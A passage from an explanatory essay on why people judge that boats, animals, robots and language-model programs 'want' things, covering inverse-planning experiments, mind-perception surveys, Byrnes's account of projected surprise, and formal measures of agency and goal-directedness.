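Dividing 0.365 by the sum of the two gives a probability of about 0.85 that the pilot is heading for the eastern dock. The probability was 0.64 after one step and 0.76 after two.

To test whether people reason like this, the researchers showed them animated dots moving through simple mazes and told them the dots were intelligent aliens. In one experiment, 16 people rated the likelihood of each of three marked goals whenever the animation paused. In another, 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw several paths and predicted what the same alien would do from a new starting place.

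The researchers compared people's answers with those of four models. Three are versions of inverse planning that allow different kinds of goal, and the fourth just assumes that the alien's goal is whatever it last moved towards. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

| Model | Goal at each pause | Goal at an earlier point | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
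| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule in the last row does surprisingly well in the first two experiments. To judge what something is after, people may often only need to look at where it is heading. The rule fails when the surroundings matter. In some mazes, the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B, but the alien went round the wall instead. At the next pause, its latest moves fitted A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely because an alien after B would have gone through the gap.

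No model did best in all three experiments. Baker and his colleagues call this a puzzle and suggest that people choose the kind of goal that fits what they have seen. That may be right, but it makes it somewhat easier to fit the theory to results after the fact. People who allow enough intermediate stops can find a goal behind any path, even that of a dead leaf in the wind. The prior therefore has to make complicated goals less probable, or every movement would look purposeful.

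The correlations also don't show that anybody multiplies probabilities in their head, only that people's answers come out much as if they did. Even so, this is the kind of walkthrough that Yudkowsky asks for, and it is topic-neutral. A "goal" in the model is just a place that an imagined planner would make for, so the explanation doesn't assume that the boat or the alien really wants anything. (Nor does it explain why wanting feels the way it does from the inside, on which Byrnes has a separate proposal.)

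### A boat with nobody in it

People in the maze experiments knew that the dots were agents because the researchers had told them. You don't know whether the boat is an agent. It might be an unmanned measuring device drifting with the current, which carries it east with a probability of 0.9 each minute.

The probability of three steps east is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, for both the drifting device and a pilot with goal A. If you thought the two equally likely before, you should still think so, and another thirty steps east wouldn't help you tell them apart. The earlier figure of 0.85 assumed that there was a pilot. If you assume that, you can easily become confident about what something wants without any evidence that it wants anything.

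Now suppose a jetty lies between the boat and the eastern dock. A pilot would steer round it with probability 0.9, whereas the device would usually bump against it and stay there, and would drift round it with probability 0.1. If the boat goes round, that evidence favours a pilot by nine to one, and your probability that there is a pilot rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

Someone with a different prior may take longer to persuade. If you knew that 99 of every 100 boats on this lake were drifting devices, one detour would raise the probability that the boat has a pilot to only about 0.08. Two would raise it to 0.45 and three to 0.88. Two people can therefore watch the same boat, reason equally well and disagree about whether it is trying to get anywhere. The boat also needs to detour around different obstacles, because if it keeps rounding the same jetty, there may just be an odd current there.

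Baker and his colleagues suggested extending their model in much this way, so that an observer would compare intentional explanations of a movement with explanations that involve no intention. The example also shows that judging that a thing wants something can track whether it adjusts its behaviour to keep heading for the same result when its surroundings change. This is a fact about the boat rather than the observer, and researchers have since proposed formal measures of it.

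By the test that Bourget and Mendelovici apply to debunking arguments, a judgment that a system wants something has good support if it rests on detours, because detours are much more common in things that steer towards a result than in things that don't. A judgment that rests on three steps east has no support. The judgment that the large triangle in Heider and Simmel's film wants something also fails the test. The triangle would not have found its way round a new wall. It went through the door because somebody moved it a little between exposures, so the plan that viewers detected was the filmmakers'.

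A system's detours around obstacles are only limited evidence that it wants something. An autopilot steering a boat to a dock might go around a jetty as reliably as a human pilot would, and adding more jetties wouldn't reveal which was steering. Any difference between them would have to be in something else, such as whether the pilot is longing to get home.

### Acting and feeling

People distinguish between working towards something and longing for it. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) analysed 2,399 online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters two at a time. The characters included a frog, a dog, a baby, several adults, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with looks, facial expressions and babble. Each survey asked one question about each pair, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain.

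The researchers then looked for groups of capacities that rose and fell together from one character to another. They found two, which they called Experience (roughly, the capacity to feel) and Agency (the capacity to act). God, for example, scored high on Agency and low on Experience. Gray and colleagues also give each capacity's loading, which measures how closely it goes with each group. Two of the capacities are close to what people mean by wanting:

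| Capacity | Loading on Experience | Loading on Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling hungry | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Desire: longing or hoping for things | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Planning: making plans and working towards a goal | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |

Desire is more closely related to feeling, and planning to acting, though both are considerably related to each. So someone who says a robot wants to reach the door may mean something closer to feeling or something closer to acting.

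When a person says that a system wants something, it matters in practice whether she is attributing Agency or Experience to it. The more Agency people attributed to a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82). The more Experience they attributed to it, the more reluctant they were to harm it (0.85). On this evidence, a person could think a machine capable of pursuing goals, and even blame it for what it does, without minding much if somebody thwarts it.

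The two dimensions come from comparisons among thirteen very different characters, and other characters or questions might have grouped the capacities differently. But according to *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, later studies have repeatedly found a similar split between bodily sensation on one side and thought and control on the other.

### Wants in chatbots

The most direct figures on whether people think language models want things come from a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). Respondents rated then-current language models on various capacities from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The average ratings were 42.8 for having their own motivations, 41.6 for deciding their own goals and 44.1 for seeking power, compared with 57.7 for thinking analytically and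 32.7 for experiencing emotions.

People were more willing to attribute goals to a model than emotions, which fits the distinction between acting and feeling. But an average of about 42 could reflect either mild doubt across the population or sharp division within it. The systems people rated were also much weaker than today's.

Later experiments found a different pattern. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues asked 470 Americans without specialist knowledge to rate language models on 40 mental capacities from 1 to 7 (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, 2025). The capacities fell into three groups, with average ratings of 4.60 for cognitive ones such as reasoning, 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for physiological ones such as feeling tired.

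"Having intentions" fell into the emotional group, along with having free will and holding beliefs. This is surprising if one expects aims to be grouped with thinking and acting. Perhaps people take a chatbot's "intentions" to mean a will of its own, and not just working towards whatever a user asks for. The 1.75 is an average for the whole group, so people may have rated intentions somewhat higher or lower. That average is only about an eighth of the way up the scale, whereas "own motivations" was over two fifths of the way up its scale in the earlier survey. The surveys differed in wording, scale and participants, so this isn't evidence that people became more sceptical between 2023 and 2024.

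Chen and her colleagues also tested whether such judgments depend on how the system is described. Before the questions, some participants watched a video less than five minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, while others watched nothing. Those who saw the companion video rated the models' capacities higher than everyone else did, 2.15 against 1.62 for emotional capacities and 5.00 against 4.47 for cognitive ones. The difference remained when they left out the five capacities the video mentioned. They replicated the effect in August 2025 with 604 people and ten of the capacities, including intentions.

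The video didn't change what language models do. It is as if someone told you that most boats on this lake have pilots, and you then reported more confidence that this boat has one, without having seen it make another detour. That would be reasonable if the person knew the lake, but each participant was given a description at random. The descriptions shifted judgments by only about half a point, so they don't account for most of what people think, but that shift doesn't depend on anything about the system.

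We also can't tell from these studies whether people judge chatbots by anything like detours, because the questions were about language models in general, not about what a particular one had done. Trying a second way of opening a file after the first has failed is a kind of detour. An experimenter could vary how often people see a program do this and ask them whether the program wants to open the file.

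Questions about consciousness get different answers and need separate treatment. When Anthis and her colleagues asked whether any robots or AIs existing in 2023 were sentient, defined as able to have positive and negative experiences, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% weren't sure. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of ChatGPT with users of Replika, a companion app. On average, Replika users rated their chatbot's sentience at 5.43, and ChatGPT users rated theirs at 2.14. Using a companion app may lead people to see more in it, but people inclined to see a mind in a chatbot may also be more likely to choose such an app.

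Neither result shows how many people think that a chatbot wants something. A person might believe that a system can suffer but has no aims beyond its instructions, or that it has aims of its own but feels nothing.

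## Why "does it really want anything?" stays open when the behaviour is known

Suppose two engineers, Nadia and Owen, watch a program try to open a file. Its first method fails, so it tries another, then looks for a backup copy. They have a full record of what it did, they know how its developers trained it, and they can run it again under any conditions they like. They also agree about what it will do if somebody deletes the backup. Nadia still says the program really wants to open the file, while Owen says it doesn't want anything and is only doing arithmetic.

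Inverse planning, in which people work backwards from actions to goals, explains how someone who sees a boat steer round a jetty comes to think there is a pilot. It doesn't explain Nadia and Owen's disagreement, because they have, in effect, already searched the whole boat. Their question looks like a residual one, which still feels open after every fact that could bear on it is known.

People can also say that a machine wants something without taking a side in this argument. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, distinguishes attributing a mental state to a robot from believing that the robot really has it. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study to measure whether people believe the states they attribute to robots are real, believe they aren't, or are undecided. Owen may well tell a colleague that the program "wants" the file, and he and Nadia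 disagree only when one of them adds "really".

### Surprise that seems to belong to the mouse

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the most direct explanation of judgments about wanting in his essay *The Active Self* (2024, revised 2026). He starts with the idea that the brain is always learning to predict what it will sense next. If you turn a rock over in your hands, it soon stops surprising you. You can't predict the individual specks in television static, but they don't matter, so you stop paying attention to them. You can still predict how the whole screen will look.

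A live mouse is different, because you can't help watching where it goes. However long you watch, you can't predict its movements in detail. At best, your brain can learn how mice typically behave and expect to keep being slightly surprised.

Byrnes thinks this expectation turns into a concept, which he calls "vitalistic force". Through mind projection, people treat a feeling of their own, probably a mixture of alertness and failed prediction, as a property of the mouse, much as they call a film scary or a joke funny. The mouse then seems unpredictable in itself, not just to people who know too little about mice.

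Surprise doesn't always have this effect. An unfamiliar, complicated clockwork machine will surprise you too, but you attribute the surprise to not knowing how the gears fit together. Byrnes compares this to seeing a white shirt under a red lamp. The shirt looks red, but you attribute the colour to the lamp and still think the shirt is white. He also suggests watching a video of the molecular machines inside a cell, then trying to picture a worm as a vast number of them. The worm begins to seem inanimate, though its movement hasn't changed.

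On Byrnes's definition, people judge that X wants Y when X seems to have vitalistic force and they also expect its unpredictable actions to end in Y. For example, when someone reaches for her coffee, you expect her to end up drinking it even though you can't predict exactly how her hand will move.

This is close to what Abram Demski calls Vingean agency, where an observer can predict an outcome better than the actions that lead to it. But Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that the everyday idea of agency also requires that nothing further back causes the wanting. Suppose an AI brainwashed him into wanting as many paperclips as possible, and he then carried out a clever plan to make them. An observer could predict the paperclips but not the steps, so he would still be an agent in Demski's sense. But people would say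 that the AI had taken away his agency.

Byrnes holds that vitalistic force isn't veridical, meaning it corresponds to nothing that exists independently of the observer. Some physical processes may be truly random, but they aren't the ones that seem alive. A Geiger counter's clicks are unpredictable even in principle, yet it seems like a mere mechanism, while Homer Simpson seems alive even in a repeat, when every frame is already fixed.

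### Determinism, hormones and "just math"

Byrnes suggests that children learn these concepts from people and animals and then apply them to their own minds, though he isn't sure about the order. For example, a child likes the thought of going outside and starts thinking of ways to do it. She can't predict which ideas will come to her, but they tend to end with her outside. This fits the pattern "X wants Y", so she comes to picture something inside her that wants to go out. Byrnes calls it the Active Self, the part of a person that seems to make decisions and exert willpower. It doesn't include reflexes or unwelcome urges.

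The Active Self seems unpredictable by nature, with no underlying cause. A deterministic mechanism can surprise people only because they don't know enough about it. Byrnes says imagining one inside the other is like imagining a square circle. Since people have used the idea of the Active Self to make correct predictions all their lives, they keep it and reject the mechanism.

On Yudkowsky's planner account of free will, determinism worries people because it sounds like an instruction to cross out options. On Byrnes's account, people see any mechanism behind an action as a threat to free will, and one that only makes the action likely as a partial threat.

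Byrnes's account also fits two of Knobe's findings, which Byrnes doesn't discuss. People think determinism would disrupt a person's decisions but not a computer's output. If the computer never seemed to have an Active Self, there is none for determinism to remove. People also think a person in a deterministic universe could give in to a craving but not resist it. Byrnes thinks people picture unwelcome urges as pressing on the Active Self from outside. Without an Active Self, the craving would remain but nothing would resist it.

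Byrnes applies the same idea to people who argue that AI is "just math" and so will never invent new science or carry out difficult plans. He thinks they see vitalistic force in human scientists and none in a computer chip, and conclude that the chip lacks something science requires. They also assume that anyone who disagrees must see that force in the chip, and so can't understand how AI works. According to Byrnes, it doesn't occur to them that human brains might do science without any such force. He is replying to one bad argument and doesn't claim to prove that such machines are possible.

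In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), Byrnes describes how learning the mechanism behind a desire can make the desire seem to vanish. Suppose someone tells you that you want lunch "merely" because your empty stomach is releasing the hormone ghrelin, which acts on cells in a brain region called the hypothalamus. You may feel that you don't really want lunch and that the hormone is controlling you like a puppet. Byrnes then says that your desire for justice depends on other cells in the hypothalamus, probably a centimetre or two away, which affect your motivation in a similar way. Many people would find that insulting, but they would go on eating lunch and caring about justice as before.

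Byrnes doesn't discuss a case like Nadia and Owen's, but his account extends to it easily. As Nadia reads the record, each new attempt on the file surprises her a little, though she can tell where the attempts are heading. Owen thinks about the arithmetic, and attributes any surprise to not having done the calculations himself. More facts about the machinery can't show that the program really wants the file, because each one gives a cause for what the program does, and real wanting seems to have no cause. "It only does that because they trained it to" is persuasive for the same reason as the remark about ghrelin. One person could also go back and forth between the two views, depending on which description she had in mind.

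### Evidence on projected surprise

In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found that people were more likely to attribute humanlike minds to things that had been made to seem less predictable. In one study, people read about gadgets that worked either reliably or erratically, and saw more of a mind in the erratic ones. Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers, gives an everyday example in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. If your car starts, you think nothing of it, but if it won't start, you give it a mind and get angry with it.

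Waytz and colleagues explain this by people's desire to understand and control their surroundings, not by projected surprise. They think that when something is hard to predict, people fall back on what they know best, which is how people think. Two of their results seem to support this. People saw more of a mind in a thing when they had an incentive to predict it correctly, and treating a thing as having a mind made it seem more predictable.

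Byrnes could accept the first result, because he says that only important unpredictability counts, and an incentive makes the unpredictability more important. The second result fits his definition of wanting, which includes a predictable outcome, but it fits less well with vitalistic force, which is an expectation of being surprised indefinitely. These experiments therefore don't decide between the two explanations.

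*Mistaking Randomness for Free Will* (Ebert and Wegner, 2011) comes closer to Byrnes's account of free will. People who performed a random sequence of actions felt freer than people who performed a fixed one, and participants judged animated figures to be acting more freely when the figures moved at random. Byrnes's account would predict both results, but feeling free isn't the same as wanting something.

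The experiments with infants are harder to reconcile with Byrnes's explanation. The infants had lost interest in the circle's jump before the test began, so the jump can hardly have surprised them, but they still seemed to treat the circle as moving toward a goal. Byrnes could reply that they saw the circle as having a goal without seeing it as wanting anything, a distinction the researchers also drew.

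Byrnes's central claim is that people judge a thing to want something because they mistake their own surprise for a property of it. No experiment appears to have tested this. The clockwork example particularly needs testing. According to *Seeing Minds in Others*, people who lack a better explanation, such as those who know little about computers, tend to explain a machine's behaviour by its intentions. Byrnes says that people who don't understand a mechanism may blame their own ignorance instead. Both could happen, but he doesn't give a rule for predicting when each will.

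The evidence Byrnes does offer concerns the Active Self. People in a trance may feel that someone else is causing their actions. Some experienced meditators report having no sense of agency, though they still write books and pursue tenure. He also quotes the theatre teacher Keith Johnstone, who wrote that the Greeks and Romans located themselves in the chest and the Japanese a little below the navel. Byrnes checked these claims and found some support for both, but no trace of another people Johnstone mentioned, the "Witla Indians".

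If these reports are accurate, a brain can model itself without a single chooser in the head, so people who feel they have one probably aren't just perceiving a fact about their brains. But the reports would be equally likely if the Active Self had nothing to do with surprise. They also describe how people see themselves, not how they see mice or programs.

### Objections from readers

Some commenters on Byrnes's essay didn't recognise the Active Self at all. One was astonished that anybody thought of themselves that way. Another looked for it in the moment between ranking the options and acting, and found nothing there in most everyday situations. The same commenter was often puzzled by other people's reluctance to accept that an AI could be conscious. Byrnes's account would predict roughly that, but this is one person's remark, and it is about consciousness rather than wanting. In January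 2026 Byrnes replaced his original term, "homunculus", with "Active Self", because he had underestimated how much people's ideas of themselves vary.

Other readers offered counterexamples. A gambling machine is unpredictable but doesn't seem alive, while an ox pulling a plough is alive but fairly predictable. A thermostat is predictable too, but one reader was willing to say it wants to keep the room at a certain temperature.

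The gambling machine is a better counterexample than television static, because gamblers care about what it does and keep watching. Byrnes could reply that gamblers know it contains a randomiser, which explains their surprise away. He could also say that people have learned to see vitalistic force in animals generally, including dull ones. Both replies are reasonable, but if Byrnes can always say that something else explained the surprise away, it is hard to see what evidence would count against his account.

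One reader complained that vitalistic force is only a name for what needs explaining. She said that if she knew only that people project their surprise onto things, she wouldn't have predicted that animals would seem to have a life force. She suggested that unpredictable behaviour instead triggers a ready-made template for minds, which includes goals, emotions, memories and beliefs.

Byrnes compared vitalistic force to the concept of cold, which begins with nerve endings that respond to low temperatures and then picks up associations with frost, shivering and unfriendly people. He thinks surprise is the core of vitalistic force in the same way. He also gave the example of a cockroach. People readily see it as wanting to hide, and nobody would be surprised to see it go round a small barrier, but some people are surprised to learn that it can remember things.

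The cockroach example is a good reason to doubt that people apply a complete template every time, but it doesn't show that surprise is the core of what they do apply. They might think the cockroach wants to hide simply because it goes round the barrier.

### A category whose features come apart

Yudkowsky applied his category network to bleggs, Pluto and the falling tree. He didn't apply it to wanting, but it fits. The central unit would stand for "wants" and would connect to features such as pursuing an end despite obstacles, making plans, feeling drawn to the end, and sincerely saying that one wants it. These features usually occur together in a hungry adult. A program might do the first two without feeling anything, and might say "I want to open the file" only because people write such sentences.

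Suppose Nadia and Owen agree, for the sake of argument, that this is true of their program. It has two of the features and lacks the other two, because its statements aren't sincere. With the figures used earlier for bleggs, the probability that it wants something would be 0.5, so anyone who reasoned that way would be undecided.

Nadia and Owen have each made up their minds, so they presumably weight the features differently. Suppose Nadia's main feature is pursuing an end, which she gives a probability of 0.99 in things that want and 0.01 in things that don't. She gives each of the other features 0.8 and 0.2. Owen uses the same figures, but his main feature is feeling.

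Nadia: 99 × 4 × ¼ × ¼ ≈ 25 to 1 that it wants something, a probability of 0.96

Owen: 4 × 4 × 1/99 × ¼ ≈ 1 to 25, a probability of 0.04

The figures are invented, but they show how two people can agree about every feature and still confidently reach opposite verdicts, as Albert and Barry did about the tree.

Researchers treat having beliefs and desires as separable from being conscious in machines. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that ordinary practice gives people some reason to attribute beliefs and desires, in an undemanding sense, to language models, but recommends more caution about phenomenal consciousness.

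*Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026) separates what a model says it prefers from whether the preference motivates it. The experimenters first looked for writing tasks, such as grant abstracts and translations from Chinese, that models do better when forcefully instructed. Models have room to improve on these tasks, so they could in principle try harder to get an outcome they prefer. The experimenters also had the models choose between pairs of outcomes, and found coherent preferences. They treat it as a separate question whether those preferences can act as incentives. People usually make some effort to get what they say they want, so the word "want" normally covers both the preference and the motivation.

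This supports the claim that the features can occur separately, but not the claim that a structure like the network makes the question feel open. Nobody seems to have tested the network on judgments about wanting.

Before they started arguing about the falling tree, Albert and Barry would have let a coin toss decide what "sound" means. Nadia and Owen could likewise agree on each of the program's features and toss a coin for the meaning of "want". If that satisfied them, the category account would explain their disagreement well. But many people would probably feel that the toss hadn't settled the question, which suggests that they were asking about something other than the word's meaning.

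### A question about feeling or treatment

Owen may really be asking whether the program feels anything. He and Nadia agree about what it does and how it works, but that doesn't settle whether there is something it is like to be the program, so they don't agree on all the facts. The question would then stay open for the same reasons as the hard problem of consciousness and wouldn't be residual. Or Nadia may be asking whether it would be wrong to frustrate the program for no reason.

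Some philosophers make these connections openly. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* discusses theories on which satisfying someone's desires makes their life go better. Compulsions are a problem for such theories, because giving in to one doesn't seem to do a person any good. Many defenders of these theories therefore count only "genuine" desires. If a genuine desire must involve phenomenal experience, a machine without experience could have desires but no welfare.

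*Desire homuncularism* is about systems that intuitively don't "really care" and have no "skin in the game". It develops Dennett's late suggestion that genuine minds need parts with simpler forms of caring, and links this to the moral standing of AIs. Using either work to explain why people in general find the question about wanting open goes beyond what it argues.

Some of the survey evidence fits this explanation. Gray and her colleagues found that people were more reluctant to harm a character the more they thought it could feel. In the study by Chen and her colleagues, ratings of whether language models have intentions went with ratings of the models' emotions, not their reasoning. But neither study asked people what they meant by "really".

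It is also unclear whether most people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, and if they don't, they can't be silently asking about it. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people readily say that a company wants or intends something but find it odd to say that a company feels depressed. They took this as evidence that ordinary people have the concept. Sytsma and Machery object that companies also differ from individual people in organisation and behaviour, so the contrast might have another cause. People who lack the concept might still be asking about pain or longing in the everyday sense, or about how to treat the machine.

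A company pursues ends and makes plans, but most people would deny that it feels anything beyond what its staff feel. The category account therefore suggests that people should wonder whether a company really wants to buy its rival, but they rarely seem to. This makes sense if the question is about feeling, because they already think they know the answer.

Compulsions seem to be evidence against the view that the question is about feeling or treatment. A man gets up twenty times a night to check that the stove is off. Nobody doubts that he has feelings or that he matters morally, but it is natural to ask whether he really wants to check the stove. On the category account, the question could arise because he pursues the end without feeling drawn to it. On Byrnes's account, it could arise because the urge seems to come from outside the man's Active Self. Defenders of the feeling-or-treatment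 view would have to find yet another question in it, such as whether checking the stove does him any good.

### Telling the explanations apart

The reader who brought up the thermostat also imagined a slightly more complex one, which keeps a room within a temperature range but varies unpredictably within it. The reader pointed out that it would meet both requirements of Byrnes's definition. A researcher could test Byrnes's account with such a device. If he is right, people should be more inclined to say that this device wants to keep the room warm than that an ordinary thermostat does, even though it is worse at holding a steady temperature. The other two explanations give no reason to expect this.

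| Test | If people project their surprise | If the features of a category conflict | If the question is about feeling or treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat varies unpredictably within its range | It seems to want more | No difference | No difference |
| People accept that a program feels nothing | Little difference | The question stays open if the other features still conflict | The question closes, unless they are asking about treatment |
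| People toss a coin to decide what "want" means | They still feel there is a fact about what it wants | They are satisfied | They still ask whether it feels or matters |

The test in the second row would be difficult to run, because nobody can show participants that a program feels nothing. A researcher could say so in a story, but participants might not accept it, just as many of Nadelhoffer's participants didn't fully accept that a story was deterministic. The researcher would have to check whether participants still assumed the program had feelings.

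A test of predictability would need a similar check. Suppose two groups watch a robot find its way out of a maze, and only the second group learns a simple rule that predicts every turn. Byrnes's account predicts that the second group will be less inclined to say that the robot wants to get out, even though both groups see the same detours. But the rule might also persuade the second group that the robot isn't planning, and the category account would then predict the same result. Telling both groups how the robot plans would help separate the two accounts, as long as the second group could still predict its turns better.

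The results might also vary from person to person. Nadia might be satisfied with a coin toss while Owen kept wondering whether the program feels anything, and an average of their answers would describe neither.

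## Whether these explanations dissolve the question about wanting

If a coin toss would satisfy Nadia but not Owen, they were probably asking different things. "Does the program really want to open the file?" can stand for at least four questions:

| Question | For the program that opens files |
|---|---|
| Prediction: does a goal predict what the system does in new conditions? | If someone moves the backup to an unfamiliar server, will the program look for it there? |
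| Inner state: does a state inside the system represent the goal and drive its behaviour? | Does something in the program stand for the open file, and would changing it change what the program tries? |
| Feeling: does the system feel anything about it? | Is a failed attempt anything like frustration for the program? |
| Source: is there an inner source of action beyond any mechanism? | Does something start the attempts that neither the code nor the input accounts for? |

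An explanation of why people attribute wants could dissolve one of these questions without dissolving the others. For each question, we can ask whether people would believe the answer was yes even if it were no.

### An inner source of action

The belief in an inner source looks the most vulnerable. If Byrnes is right, a mouse seems to act from a source of its own because people project their surprise onto it. The mouse would surprise them just as much if its nerves and muscles accounted for everything it did, so their impression isn't evidence of an inner source. People get the same impression where there is clearly no such source, as when they watch Homer Simpson in a repeat. Byrnes's essay *The Active Self* adds that the ancient Greeks couldn't predict lightning and attributed it to Zeus.

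Explaining the impression doesn't show that there is no source, just as explaining a mirage doesn't show that there is no lake. But Nadia and Owen also have the program's code, its input and any random numbers it used. If they run it again with all of these the same, it makes the same attempts in the same order, so there is nothing left for a further source to explain.

So the answer to "Is there an inner source?" is no for the program. Only questions that presuppose a source dissolve, such as which attempts came from the program itself and which came from its training. Owen's "only doing arithmetic" also becomes less impressive, because it contrasts the program with something nobody has found in a brain either. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) similarly argues that if free will required an inner homunculus, neither AI systems nor people would be likely to have it.

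Nobody has tested Byrnes's central claim, so this debunking account might be wrong. The case against a source in the program would still hold, since it depends on the record of what the program did. The case is weaker for people, because nobody has a comparable record of a brain. Some philosophers hold that people begin some of their actions without any earlier event settling what they will do. Byrnes's account, if correct, removes whatever support this view gets from how choosing feels, but the view may have other support.

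### The part of the judgment that can be checked

Byrnes's definition of "X wants Y" includes a claim about outcomes, which can be false, in addition to the vitalistic force that people project. If a mouse keeps walking past the cheese, someone who says it wants the cheese is wrong about the mouse.

Even the part about outcomes depends a little on the observer, since one person may easily predict an action that another can't. An engineer who could calculate every step of the program could predict all its actions. But she would still find that it opens the file from many different starting points and tries another route when she blocks one. These are facts about the program, so a judgment based on them depends at least partly on the truth. The explanations therefore don't dissolve the prediction question, though people can still answer it badly, for example because of a video that presents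 chatbots as companions.

The belief in an inner state is less secure. People usually form it without looking inside anything, and they form it even about cardboard triangles, so their confidence may be weak evidence that the state exists. But researchers can look inside a program to check. Explaining why people hold the belief can therefore remove their current reasons for an answer without showing that the question is confused.

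The same is true of feeling, except that researchers don't agree on how to look for it. A language model's sentences about longing, like its expressions of puzzlement about consciousness, are weak evidence, but it is still meaningful to ask whether the model feels anything. The dispute over whether solving the meta-problem of consciousness would leave anything to explain applies to that question too. If strong illusionism is true, no program, dog or person has phenomenal feelings.

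### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

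Choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two figures swap. They also swap if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. In both cases, a mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left once it has had time to learn about the change. A toy that always rolls right would do equally well at first, but it wouldn't switch.

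The experimenters can also find out whether the mouse cares about something for its own sake. Suppose they make its chance of finding cheese the same wherever it ends up. If the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese, it will stop adjusting to the ice.

By this definition, a rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat isn't one either. It still regulates the temperature when somebody opens a window, but if you replace the heater with a cooler, it will switch the cooler on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Once training stops, the policy is frozen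 and generally can't adapt, but the training process could have produced a different one.

Language models are a less clear case. Their training has usually stopped too, but a model can respond to what it reads. If Nadia tells the program that the "open" command now deletes files, it may stop using the command. Whether it counts as an agent then depends on which changes it can take into account, which she can test.

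### How well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. By its measure, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that you can predict its choices by supposing that it pursues the goal.

To calculate this, they imagine a range of choosers who pursue the goal with different degrees of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. They find the chooser that best predicts what the system does, then subtract what one would achieve by guessing. In words, their formula is:

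goal-directedness = the maximum, over imagined choosers, of the average of Σ [ln P(choice | chooser) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)]

The sum is over the system's decisions, and the average is over what it actually does. Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with a probability of 0.8. The imagined chooser that predicts it best also does so with a probability of 0.8, which gives:

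0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, which is reasonable because avoiding the cheese every time is no more likely to be an accident than finding it every time. The researchers mention that anyone who dislikes this result can give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score.

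In tests of the measure, simulated agents had to reach a corner of a grid while the wind pushed them towards a cliff. When the target area was made larger, the agents' scores on the measure fell. Many policies would reach an easy target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it.

The score depends heavily on how one describes the goal. Anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score if its "goal" is to do exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it produces. For Nadia's program, the outcome to measure is whether the file is open. The score also covers only the conditions in which someone ran the system. Because a goal may predict behaviour very well in those conditions and fail in others, MacDermott and colleagues suggest also changing the conditions, as Kenton and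 colleagues do.

A system may also miss its goal because it can't reach it. In 2025 Tom Everitt and his colleagues therefore first estimated language models' abilities, then compared what the models did on a task with the best those abilities allowed. They found that goal-directedness is measurably different from performance, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

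Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so we couldn't tell a mouse looking for the black hole from one wandering about. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

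They are right that the observer chooses which goals to test. But many of their questions can be tested. You could offer the mouse a different cheese, or feed it first. Once the observer has specified a goal and the conditions, she doesn't decide how well the goal predicts what the mouse does. In the black hole example, the conditions are uninformative, as they are when the boat drifts due east and both a pilot and the current would take it that way.

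Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculations soon become unmanageable when two mice compete and each has to guess what the other will do. This is a serious practical limit for systems that deal with people, but being hard to calculate doesn't make a quantity subjective.

### Looking for the goal inside

Arghal and colleagues looked for both a goal in a language model's behaviour and a representation of that goal inside the model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to move one square at a time to a marked square. Rotating or reflecting the maze did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

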